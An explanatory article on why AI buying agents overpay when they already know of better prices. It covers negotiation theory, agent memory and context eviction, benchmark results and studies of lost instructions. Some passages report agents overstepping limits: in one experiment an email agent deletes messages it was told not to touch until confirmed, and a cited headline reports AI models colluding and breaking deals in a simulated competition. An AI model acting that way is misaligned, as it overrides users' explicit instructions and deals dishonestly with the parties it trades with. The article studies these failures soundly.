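# Why AI agents ignore outside options they already know about

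## What an outside option is and what using one requires

An outside option is what a party to a negotiation can get without making the deal, such as another seller's quote, another job or a trial. A party is better off walking away from any deal worse than its outside option. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents do this when they buy and sell on someone's behalf. An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to message suppliers, compare offers and place orders. Sometimes the agent has a rival quote in its own records and agrees to a worse price anyway.

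Take a small purchase. A buyer wants an item that it values at 150. A second seller has quoted 100, the quote still stands, and switching to that seller would cost another 5. The seller at the table asks for 118. Measured against 150, that looks fine, since the buyer comes out 32 ahead. But the buyer would come out 45 ahead by going elsewhere (150 − 100 − 5), so accepting 118 wastes 13. The most it should pay at this table is

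min(150, 100 + 5) = 105.

That figure is the buyer's reservation price, the worst price at which it should still accept. The quote changes the right decision only for offers between 105 and 150. Below 105 the buyer accepts whether or not it remembers the quote, and above 150 it refuses either way. Forgetting the quote therefore does no harm in many deals, so the habit is easy to miss.

Negotiation teachers call a party's best alternative its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton coined in their book *Getting to Yes*. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as the highest payoff among a party's outside options. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) reduces the idea to a question about any proposed deal, "as compared to what?", and corrects some misreadings. A BATNA can itself be a negotiated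 deal with somebody else, and it can change during the talks. It need not be attractive, so every party has one, even if it is only unemployment. Sometimes it is to keep negotiating with the same counterpart, since a sole supplier and its only big customer will still be dealing with each other after a "no". Sebenius dislikes equating BATNA with "outside option" for this reason, though the two are much the same for a buyer holding a rival's quote.

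People also get this wrong, in both directions. The Program on Negotiation's *BATNA Basics* (2012), a Harvard Law School report, describes a man named Shapiro who owned 49% of a construction company worth about $20 million. His partner offered $8.5 million for the shares. Shapiro thought his fair share was $10 million, so he refused and went to court. His lawyers could have told him that he had a 70% chance of winning $10 million and a 30% chance of ending up with $3 million, at a cost of $500,000 either way. The trial was therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.5 = $7.4 million, which was his reservation price. He turned down $1.1 million more than his alternative was worth because he compared the offer with the $10 million he thought was fair instead of the expected value of a trial.

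### Quotes, past prices and budgets

Shapiro's $10 million was a reference price, a figure that suggests what its holder might get but that the holder cannot simply accept. List prices and prices paid before are also reference prices. The term comes from marketing research, where *Empirical Generalizations from Reference Price Research* defines it as "an internal standard against which observed prices are compared" and reports good evidence that shoppers form the standard partly from past prices. According to *Reference Price* (1997), most researchers model it as a weighted average of the prices a shopper remembers. If the last two purchases cost 100 and 110 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the reference price is 103. Some models also include the price trend or how often the brand goes on sale. Other researchers doubt that shoppers remember past prices well.

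Judging an agent requires distinguishing a rival quote from a past price. Suppose the buyer in the example has no rival quote but knows that this seller took 100 last month. Its reservation price goes back up to 150. If the seller really won't go below 118, buying still leaves the buyer 32 better off, while refusing leaves it with nothing. The past price is evidence that the seller may still accept 100, so the buyer ought to make a counteroffer before paying 118. Paying without trying is poor bargaining, but the buyer has not taken a deal worse than its alternative. A record of rising prices on repeat orders is therefore evidence only of poor bargaining.

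A budget limit caps what the buyer may spend, based on available funds or a manager's decision, but carries no information about what else is available. With a budget of 130, the buyer can accept the price of 118 and still overpay by 13. An agent that checks prices only against its budget can therefore overpay while appearing disciplined. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) separates the two in its simulated supply negotiations. The customer's budget is part of its private information, and the outside option is what each side falls back on if nobody has accepted an offer by the deadline.

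One of their rule-based negotiators also shows that an outside option matters well before the deadline. It starts with an ambitious target and moves it toward the value of its outside option as time runs out. In the example, a buyer that opens at 80 and concedes in a straight line toward 105 would accept anything up to 92.50 at the halfway mark. Sebenius complains that human negotiators tend to think of the BATNA as a last resort, when it should inform their preparation and offers from the start.

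### When paying more than a known price makes sense

The simple minimum above assumes that both sellers offer the same thing. When they don't, the buyer has to compare gains instead of prices. Write v for what the item on the table is worth to the buyer, v′ for what the alternative is worth, p′ for the alternative's price and c for the cost of switching. The reservation price is then

v − max(0, v′ − p′ − c).

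The formula takes what this item is worth and subtracts whatever the buyer could gain elsewhere, or zero if buying elsewhere would be a loss. With v = v′ = 150 it returns 105, as before. If this item is better and worth 170, it returns 125, and 118 becomes a good price. Similarly, if having the item a week sooner is worth 15 to the buyer, it can pay up to 120 instead of 105.

In one example from *BATNA Basics*, a shopper haggles over a rug while a nearby stall sells an identical one for $100, so paying more than $100 makes no sense. In another, a homeowner named Larry finds a policy 30% cheaper than his insurer's renewal rate and nearly switches, but then reads the coverage terms and works out that his current insurer is offering the better deal. According to *BATNA Basics*, clear-cut cases like the rug are rare in practice. A test that offers an agent two identical goods resembles the rug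 case, so the right answer is clear but the situation is somewhat artificial.

A quote can also lapse. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-205*, one state's text of a widely adopted American rule on sales, makes a merchant's offer binding without payment only if the merchant has signed it and its terms promise to hold it open. The promise then lasts for the stated time, or for a reasonable time if the offer states none, and never longer than three months. A price mentioned in a chat message three weeks ago may be worth nothing. Suppose the buyer puts the chance that the quote still stands at 60%, and would have to go without the item if it doesn't. The expected gain from walking away falls from 45 to 27, and the reservation price rises to 123. Accepting 118 is now correct. (Asking the other seller would usually be better still, if there is time to ask.)

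Market conditions also change, which matters most for past prices. A seller who accepted 100 before a shortage may have no reason to accept it afterward, and a buyer who insists on last month's price may go without stock. So before anyone can call a price of 118 a mistake, they need to know that the goods match, the quote is still valid, and nothing has happened since to explain the difference.

### How a language-model agent works

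Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model only reads and produces text. Software around it, usually called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. A programming agent might request to run a command, and a buying agent might request to send a message to a supplier. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user, which ends the turn.

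Codex sends the conversation's history with every query because the model does not retain it between queries. A quote that arrived an hour ago can affect the next offer only if the prompt contains its text or something derived from it.

The prompt also has to fit in the model's context window, which is the text the model can read when it produces its next output. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, gives a limit of one million tokens for most of the company's current models. A larger window can hold more facts, but the guide says that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, an effect it calls context rot.

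When a long task overflows the context window, the harness has to drop some of the text. The bluntest method is eviction, which removes the oldest text first. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a simulation where an agent runs online shops for a year and haggles with suppliers over stock. Every model call counts as a turn, so the turns are much shorter than Bolin's. When the text passes 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes whole turns, oldest first, until it has freed 60,000. It always keeps the system message, the opening request and the two newest turns. About fifty turns fill the window, so a price agreed a hundred turns ago is gone unless the agent has since written it down or looked it up again.

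*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) describes two gentler methods. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, which may or may not include the quote. Tool-result clearing deletes old tool outputs but keeps a record that the call took place, on the assumption that the agent can fetch the result again. That assumption is less reliable for a supplier's quote than for a file, because the supplier may quote a different price next week. Supplier replies are the kind of text that reaches a buying agent as a tool result, so this method can delete them.

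Persistent memory is the usual remedy for eviction from the context window. The harness stores notes outside the window, and the agent can read them back. Agents in *E-Commerce Bench* can keep up to 20 notes, each with a title and some text, and their instructions specify exactly when eviction will happen. But the agent has to decide to write a note and later decide to read it. Once the agent reads the note, its text is in the window and can be evicted again.

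Most current models also write reasoning text before a message or tool call. A buying agent might use it to calculate that its ceiling is 105. Whether that calculation remains available later depends on the model. According to Anthropic, its newer models keep earlier reasoning in the context window by default, but with older models the system removes it when a new user message arrives. An agent using one of the older models may therefore have to recalculate its ceiling when a reply arrives if it didn't state the ceiling in its previous message.

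### From knowing a price to acting on it

For the quote of 100 to stop the purchase at 118, the agent has to do four things.

1. Keep the fact. The quote has to survive in the window or in a note, together with the details that make it usable: which seller, which item, good until when.
2. Bring it to mind. The agent has to open the note, or pick one line out of tens of thousands of tokens, at the moment when the offer of 118 comes in. Nothing in that offer mentions the other seller.
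3. Compare it with the offer. The agent has to add the switching cost, get 105, and set 118 against that number. The item's value of 150, the budget and the seller's opening price are all lying around as tempting substitutes.
4. Let the comparison settle the action. The agent has to send a refusal or a counteroffer. A model can write in its reasoning that 118 is too much and then accept it.

Saying that an agent "brings a fact to mind" is a loose way of saying that the fact affects its next output. An observer can only infer this, either from the agent's reasoning text or by removing the fact and seeing how the output changes.

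Research on agent memory makes similar distinctions, but doesn't always divide failures the same way. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an assistant that recommends a spring picnic in an open field to a user whose pollen allergy is on record. The memory system may have failed to fetch the allergy (retrieval), the model may have failed to extract the constraint from the right stretch of conversation (comprehension), or the model may have had the constraint in plain words and ignored it (application). Application here covers both comparing and acting. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses two main categories, and its "retrieval failure" includes notes that were too thin to help, which the list above would count as a failure to keep the fact. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) separates evidence that never reached the model from evidence "retrieved-but-unused",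 and has a further category for values that were truncated or garbled, which is a real risk for prices. These differences make the studies' percentages hard to compare.

A bad deal does not by itself show which step failed. The agent that paid 118 may have lost the quote to eviction 200 turns earlier. It may have had a note that it never opened, compared 118 with 150, or worked out 105 correctly and accepted 118 anyway. It may also have done nothing wrong, if the quote had expired. The supplier receives the same order in every case. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in memory systems generally, each stage produces well-formed output even when it goes wrong. In the paper's example, a small model updating its notes overwrites a fact about the user's car with an unrelated remark about hiking. The update is a valid operation, and the error shows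 up only when someone asks about the car.

Finding the step that failed requires an intervention. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) replaces parts of the memory system with perfect substitutes, one after another, and measures how the score changes. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent comparing prices faces 100 offers that it should refuse. It refuses 40 when it relies on its own notes and searches, 55 when the experimenter fetches the right note each time, and 80 when the experimenter supplies the original quote in full. The first gain, of 15, suggests that the agent failed to find the right note. The second, of 25, suggests that its notes didn't record the quote adequately. It made the remaining 20 mistakes with the full quote in front of it.

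*Your Agents Are Aging Too* presents such profiles as pointing to a candidate stage, not as an exact causal breakdown. This caution applies to prices because pasting a quote just above the offer both returns it to the context window and makes it much harder to overlook than before. The swaps also don't show whether the agent made the last 20 mistakes because it compared badly or because it compared well and acted otherwise. To find out, the experimenter can ask the agent for the highest price it should accept. An agent that answers 105 and then pays 118 has made the comparison but not acted on it.

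## Paying more for the same item on a later order

An agent that runs a shop buys the same goods repeatedly, so it soon has past prices to compare new ones with. The first shop experiments did not measure whether agents made that comparison, but they showed agents ignoring other useful facts. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), the agent sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and it did not change course when a customer pointed this out.

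In that case, the agent ignored its customers' outside option. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking its own costs, and sold some at a loss. After a discussion about its discount codes, it announced that it would abolish them, but it was offering them again within days. The agent had tools for keeping notes, yet Anthropic still describes learning and memory as substantial challenges. These are anecdotes about one older model, and many of its customers were trying to make it misbehave.

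Andon Labs also simulates such a business. In its Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000. In a newer version, the models run competing machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished highest there with an average of $11,182, though competition makes that figure hard to compare with the estimate for humans. A final balance is also not enough to tell whether an agent overpaid for its stock, or whether it had a better price on record when it did.

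### A year of orders from suppliers with fixed rules

*E-Commerce Bench*, from August 2026, does measure this. Fan and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen team, gave each agent ¥100,000 and up to four online shops to run for 365 simulated days. They tested 18 models, five times each. Every agent had the same 128,000-token window, with the eviction and the 20 notes described earlier.

In Vending-Bench, language models play the suppliers, so the same offer can get different answers in different runs, and a persuasive agent might talk a supplier into an absurd price. Fan and colleagues instead use a program to make every pricing decision, with rules adapted from TERMS-Bench, an earlier negotiation test. A language model only puts the decisions into words, and if it misstates a price, the program's price still applies.

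Each item has a floor, the lowest price at which an honest supplier will sell it. The floor is the same for every honest supplier and stays the same all year, but the agent never sees it. The agent does see a market reference price, a public figure for roughly what customers pay. A supplier's opening quote is about halfway between the floor and the reference price, and varies slightly at random from order to order.

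The program never accepts a bid from the agent that is below the supplier's floor. It accepts any other bid with a probability that rises with the size of the bid and the number of rounds so far. If it rejects such a bid, the supplier lowers its quote by a share of the gap between the quote and the floor. That share is smaller if the agent has been raising its bids quickly. The supplier may walk away from a low bid after several rounds, but never from one above its floor.

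About a quarter of the 576 suppliers are fraudulent, and some of those have inflated floors. The price comparison covers only the 424 honest suppliers.

### How the benchmark measures overpayment

Suppose that an item has a floor of 100 and a market reference price of 200, and that an agent buys it three times from one supplier, for 110, 120 and 130. The first step is to convert each price into a position between the floor and the reference price:

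position = (price − floor) / (reference price − floor).

The three positions are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Fan and colleagues compare each order after the first with the lowest position the agent had already reached with that supplier. The second order is 0.10 above that position and the third is 0.20 above it. An order at or below the lowest earlier position counts as zero. They call the average over all repeat orders AnchorRegret, which is 0.15 here.

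This number alone doesn't show that prices rose. An agent whose prices jump around at random will also pay more than its own best price most of the time. The last step therefore keeps the prices and shuffles their order. Three prices can come in six orders, which give average overpayments of 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. The mean of these is 0.083. Dividing the actual overpayment by that mean gives the AnchorRatio:

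0.15 / 0.083 = 1.8.

A ratio of 1 means the order of the prices was no better or worse than chance. If the agent had paid 130, then 120, then 110, its ratio would have been 0. The benchmark's calculation pools all of an agent's repeat purchases in a run, uses 400 random reshuffles, and averages the ratios over the five runs.

An agent that pays exactly 110 every time gets no credit for consistency under this ratio, because those purchases have no overpayment in any order and so add nothing to the numerator or denominator. The ratio also doesn't depend on how large the price differences are, so prices of 110, 111 and 112 give 1.8 as well.

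A model with a higher ratio can still overpay less. Fable 5 has a ratio of 1.57, against 1.22 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the timing of its prices was worse, but its prices varied much less. Multiplying each model's ratio by its average overpayment after reshuffling gives an actual overpayment of roughly 0.04 of the bargaining range for Fable 5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On an item with a range of ¥100, Fable 5 would overpay by about ¥4 per unit and GPT-5.6 Sol by about ¥10. Claude Opus 4.7 got the best prices of all 18 models and still had a ratio of 1.42.

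### An agent that quoted its old price and paid more

In one of the paper's transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol restocks a health product on day 83 from a supplier called Ridge Express. The floor price was ¥101.27 and the market reference price was ¥199.75. The agent had bought its previous lot of 50 for ¥103.11 each, less than ¥2 above the floor.

| Agent's bid | Supplier's counteroffer |
|---|---|
| ¥102.00 | ¥131.44 |
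| ¥103.11 | ¥118.92 |
| ¥110.00 | ¥116.74 |

The agent wrote with its second bid, "Our last 50-unit lot was ¥103.11," and asked for the same price again. It called its third bid final, but then accepted ¥116.74 per unit, ¥13.63 more than last time and ¥681.50 more for the lot. The overpayment was 14% of the ¥98.48 gap between the floor and reference prices. The agent bought this item from Ridge Express nine times that year, and the price never returned to its earlier level.

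Of the four steps in the previous section, the agent had kept the old price in memory, recalled it, and even used it as an argument, but it did not hold to the figure. It should have kept bargaining. Refusing to buy would also have been a mistake, because at ¥116.74 the agent could still expect to make about ¥83 on each unit before other costs.

Fan and colleagues illustrate this item with a supplier type labeled candid. If Ridge Express is of that type, an estimate based on the published rules gives the second bid a 40–45% chance of success, and the agent was unlucky. Repeating ¥103.11 in three more messages would then have had a nearly 90% chance of securing that price. Each message takes 30 minutes of a 600-minute working day, but GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have had the time. Judging by its mix of tool calls, it used less than a third of its working hours over the year.

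The agent could also have tried other suppliers. Messaging ten suppliers takes the same 30 minutes as messaging one, and any honest supplier of the item would have had the same floor. The agent could not have known about the common floor, but by asking, it would have learned whether it had an outside option worth using against Ridge Express.

### Results for the 18 models

Over the 90 runs, the agents placed 8,647 repeat orders for an item they had already bought from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, the prices came in a worse order than random reshuffles of the same prices would have given on average. The median ratio of the actual result to the reshuffled average was 1.369, where a ratio above 1 is worse than chance. The difference was too large to attribute to chance for 15 of those 16 models; the exception was GPT-5.5, at 1.04. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.918, was also indistinguishable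 from a random order. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did clearly better than chance, with a ratio of 0.834.

GLM 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, is fairly typical. It overpaid by 0.117 of the bargaining range on an average repeat order, and reshuffling would have reduced that to 0.084. Qwen3.5-Plus has the highest ratio, 1.860, but this is based on only 48 repeat orders because the model went bankrupt in four of its five runs. Fan and colleagues also found the pattern within single runs, with a statistically clear upward drift in 44 of the 88 they tested separately.

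The agents hardly ever ended a negotiation with an honest supplier by refusing. Of the 12,060 such negotiations that reached a conclusion, 73 ended without a deal, and the agent refused in 72 of those. These figures may overstate how compliant the agents were. The agents also left 1,610 negotiations unfinished, about 11% of all those they opened with honest or fraudulent suppliers, and some of these may have been unstated refusals. An honest supplier's price also usually leaves room for a profit, so refusing outright would often have been a mistake.

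Qwen3.8-Max-Preview comes from the team that built the benchmark, and the paper's abstract highlights the model's learning over the year. The ranking depends on the measure, however. Fan and colleagues also calculated how much of the bargaining range each agent captured in the second half of its negotiations compared with the first. By that simpler measure, Claude Opus 4.7 comes first with a gain of 0.011 and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview is flat at 0.001, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Their reason for ranking by AnchorRatio is reasonable, since it separates 53 of the 153 possible pairs of models and the simpler measure separates only 15. The team has released its code, so outsiders can repeat the test. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results on this measure for models released since August.

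### Order size, luck and the choice of supplier

Neither smaller orders nor higher supplier costs can explain these results, though either might raise the price of a later order in a real market. None of the pricing formulas contains the quantity, so GPT-5.6 Sol's talk of "recurring-volume" had no effect on Ridge Express. The agents' records show the same floor for an item on every repeat order. The opening quote varies without an upward trend, and the records don't preserve it. Suppliers also keep the same bargaining style from one order to the next.

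Luck plays some part in the ratios. The random draws depend only on the supplier, the item and how many times the agent has bought it, so every model that places a third order with Ridge Express for the same item faces the same draws. An unlucky draw on a popular item could therefore raise the ratios of several models at once, which means the models' results are not fully independent. Still, this seems unlikely to explain a consistent rise for 15 models across many different items.

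The agents' choice of supplier is a more serious problem for the comparison. Suppose an agent tries two suppliers of the same item and happens to pay 105 to one and 120 to the other, though both average 112 over many orders. It sensibly returns to the first and then pays about 112 on average. Its record with that supplier now shows a low price followed by higher ones, although the agent has forgotten nothing and the supplier hasn't changed. Abandoning a supplier after one bad price has a similar effect, because the record then ends on a high price. Reshuffling doesn't correct for either habit, because it starts from the suppliers the agent chose to go back to. These choices could account for some of the excess above 1, but the published figures don't show how much.

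Even so, agents could have avoided most of the overpayment. The price floor never changed, so an agent that insisted on its best earlier price would usually have got it again, regardless of why it was buying from that supplier.

The agents couldn't know that the earlier price was still available. The simulated calendar includes a factory fire, a typhoon and, in November, a shortage of raw materials. An agent that read the news of the shortage might reasonably expect to pay more, but the shortage only delays deliveries and doesn't change suppliers' prices. Suppliers also close permanently after 10 to 20 orders, so the agent can no longer use what it learned about how they bargain. The benchmark shows that agents fail to recover a price that is still available, but it doesn't show whether they would overpay as much where costs really change.

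### Forgetting, sparse notes and weak use of experience

Fan and colleagues suggest three reasons why the agents fail to improve over the year, but say their results don't show which of the three are responsible. Eviction may have removed the message with the old price. The agents may not have written the price down, since they made little use of their notes. And a model's weights don't change during a run, so it can only improve by reasoning about its own records. Fan and colleagues also liken the pattern to anchoring, in which a number seen early influences later offers.

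The agents used their notes sparingly. Calls to the memory tool made up 2.1% of all calls, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote a note. The agents also showed signs of forgetting, since 746 of their 2,180 searches for products and suppliers repeated an earlier search from the same run word for word. Some of these repeats may have been deliberate, for instance to see which suppliers were left after one had closed down. The repeats took only about 83 minutes per run, out of a working year of 219,000 minutes.

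If forgetting were the main cause, models that lost less text or used their notes more should have had lower ratios, but the published figures only loosely match this pattern.

| Model | AnchorRatio | Repeat orders, all runs | Memory calls per run | Evictions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0.83 | 773 | 38.2 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.92 | 175 | 12.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 700 | 135.2 | 57.0 |
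| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.22 | 913 | 55.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.42 | 222 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.51 | 733 | 53.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.86 | 48 | 0.0 | 7.4 |

GPT-5.5 used its notes most and had the third-lowest ratio, and the model that wrote no notes had the highest. The models in between show little pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost far more text than Claude Opus 4.7 and used its notes about as rarely, but had a lower ratio. Kimi K3 used its notes about as often as GPT-5.6 Sol and lost much less text, but had a higher ratio. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't rule out forgetting, but it doesn't strongly support it either. The number of memory calls also doesn't show what the notes contained, since an agent could use all 20 to record shipping routines and never record a price.

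Even after eviction, the agent could sometimes still look up the old price. One of its tools lists the goods in its warehouse and what it paid for them. If some of the last lot was still there, a ten-minute check would have shown the most recent price, though not necessarily the lowest.

The Ridge Express order shows that an agent can overpay even when it can see the old price. It is unknown how many other repeat orders were like this, because the results record what the agents paid but not what they remembered at the time. The benchmark could help tell these cases apart if its harness showed agents their own price history before each repeat order. If the ratios then fell to 1 or below, the agents had mostly been missing the information, but if they stayed near 1.4, the agents had been failing to act on it.

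## How facts are lost over long conversations and episodes

The year-long shop simulation could not show whether the agents had lost their old prices or still had them in view and overpaid anyway. Suppose that at turn 5 of a long buying task, a seller quotes an agent 100 per unit for at least 50 units and promises to hold the price for 30 days. The agent then works on other orders. At turn 200, with the quote still valid, another seller asks 118 for the same item. Switching costs 5, so the agent should pay at most 105.

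By turn 200, the harness may have removed the quote from the context window, or the quote may still be there, 195 turns back, but influence the next message less than it would have at turn 6. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) makes a similar distinction for an agent's goals. "Commitment drift" means that the goal no longer appears in the text the model reads, and "binding drift" means that the goal is still there but the model has stopped connecting it to the object it concerns. A larger window delays removal but doesn't help the model use what remains, so the two problems need different fixes.

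### Eviction removes the oldest text

Eviction under the *E-Commerce Bench* settings would delete this entire quote, including the seller's name and the expiry date, long before turn 200.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a crude form of eviction that keeps only the five latest turns. They put a standing instruction, such as not deleting emails without confirmation, into the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. Almost none of these instructions survived. They also tested 126 instructions from real GitHub issues, using the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues, and 17.5% survived. In some of those sessions, the agent had repeated the instruction while working, which put a copy near the end. A buying agent that writes "B's quote of 100 still stands" every few turns would protect the quote in the same way.

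### Summaries keep the gist and drop the details

When the harness replaces the history with a summary, a model chooses what to keep. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later. At turn 100, there may be little sign that a quote from turn 5 will matter at turn 200, so the summary may leave it out.

*KVMem* (2026) states the consequence formally. Let H₁ be a history in which the first seller quoted 100, and H₂ one in which it quoted 115. Suppose both produce the same summary, "B made a competitive offer," so that C(H₁) = C(H₂). The right response to a price of 118 depends on the history, because the agent's ceiling is 105 in H₁ and 120 in H₂. But the model reads the same text in both cases, so the summary can't lead it to the right response in both.

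Prices are especially likely to be lost. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summarizing discards specific numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first, while the broad pattern survives. A summary of the quote would lose the 100, the minimum order and the 30 days, but keep the impression that B was cheap.

Estimates of how much gets lost vary widely. Across the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, 17% of the inserted instructions survived on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of 269 user constraints in 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. One reason for the gap is that Wang and colleagues' inserted instructions had little to do with the surrounding text. But even with instructions from real GitHub issues, no method they tried kept more than 28.6%. The summarizing model and its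 prompt probably also matter a great deal. Smaller open-weight models wrote most of Wang and colleagues' summaries, while Salle and colleagues' sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The summaries in those sessions dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue working, which leaves out many rules that matter only for doing the work correctly. Neither team tested whether a price would be lost, but by the same reasoning a rival quote is at risk, because a buying agent can keep placing orders without it.

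Repeated summarizing loses more facts, because each summary draws on the previous one. In another of Salle and colleagues' experiments, agents had to rebuild a program while obeying three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. If every summary had dropped 31% of the surviving rules, as the first did, about 97% would have been gone by the tenth, but only 64% were. The loss was probably slower because the models differ so much. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

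Little of this shows up in ordinary benchmark scores. Summarizing after 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 meant many more summaries per run but did not measurably change task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues point out that the goal in such benchmarks is fixed and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can reread most of what a summary omits. A buying agent can do the same only if it has access to old supplier messages and reopens them. Saving the entire history to a file, with a pointer in the summary, didn't improve scores for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it on one benchmark.

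Wang and colleagues also tested how losing an instruction affects an agent's behavior. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the harness summarized the conversation. After the summary, when prompted only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

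| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the instruction | 25 | 2 |
| Dropped the instruction | 75 | 28 |

When the researchers restated the instruction right after the summary, deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions, so the missing instruction explains a bit more than half of the deletions. In those 13 sessions, the agent disobeyed an instruction it had just received, perhaps because some summaries had recast the task as deleting emails.

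### Text that stays in the window

Agents often shorten the text before the context window is full, even though removing text is risky. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that this can be worthwhile because of context rot. Developers have to weigh the risk of losing the quote in an early summary against the risk that the model will overlook it if they wait.

The best-known result on overlooked text, from 2023, is that models of the time used information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. This became known as "lost in the middle." Not all later measurements show the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues moved their instruction from the start of the history to the middle and then to the end, most of the summarizing models kept it more often the later it came. They think this happened because the instruction was closer to the request for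 a summary. Length also mattered. In one set of agent histories, the best summarizers kept around 90% of the instructions from a 10,000-token history but far fewer from a 100,000-token one. These tests measure what a model keeps in a summary, which is not quite the same as what it uses in a decision.

*TIDE* (2026), a set of diagnostic measures for agents, looks at decisions more directly. It includes "memory recall lag," the delay between learning a critical fact and using it. The paper measures this in AlfWorld, a simulated household where an agent might have to find a mug and put it in a cabinet. If the agent last saw the mug at step 3 and picks it up at step 15, the lag is 12 steps. Lags are mostly short in successful runs, while failed runs have a long tail of high values. The paper concludes that agents reason badly across many steps even when they have found the critical information.

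That may be true, but an agent that wanders for other reasons also has more time to build up long lags, so the failure could be causing the lags. The measure also restarts whenever the agent sees the object again. In the buying example, an agent that used the quote at turn 200 would have a lag of 195 if it had last seen it at turn 5, but a lag of 2 if it had looked it up again at turn 198. If it paid 118 without using the quote, there would be no lag to record.

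*TIDE* also varied how many past turns an agent could see. Most of the benefit came from the latest five. In a grid puzzle where the current position is always fully visible, several models did worse with their history than without it. History helped every model in a simulated web shop, where the agent has to remember what it has looked at. Asking four small models to summarize their own history lowered their scores in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. A developer who tuned a harness on tasks like these might reasonably keep only the last five turns, but that would be a poor choice for an agent that has to remember a quote that is valid for a month.

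Some failures in long runs seem to have little to do with the context window. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, every model tested in the original Vending-Bench had some runs that went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The timing of these meltdowns showed no clear relation to when the window filled.

### When instructions arrive in pieces

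A model can also mishandle information in a conversation much shorter than its context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. The instructions covered writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving math problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn.

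The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came in full. They kept 95% of their original performance when the same reworded pieces came in a single message, so the rewording caused little of the drop. Reasoning models did about as badly as the others.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, roughly what it achieves on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, which suggests that the models lost more consistency than ability. For the same instruction, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart.

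In their explanation, a model that lacks a detail first assumes one, gives a full answer, and then builds on that answer instead of revising it when the real detail arrives. In the code and math tasks, the model scored 30.9 on average when it first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. This is only a correlation, and a confusing request could cause both an early answer and a wrong one. Answers also grew longer with each attempt, as if the model were adding to the old one. A buying agent might similarly decide at turn 2 that anything below 150 is acceptable, then fail to lower that ceiling after it receives the quote of 100 at turn 5.

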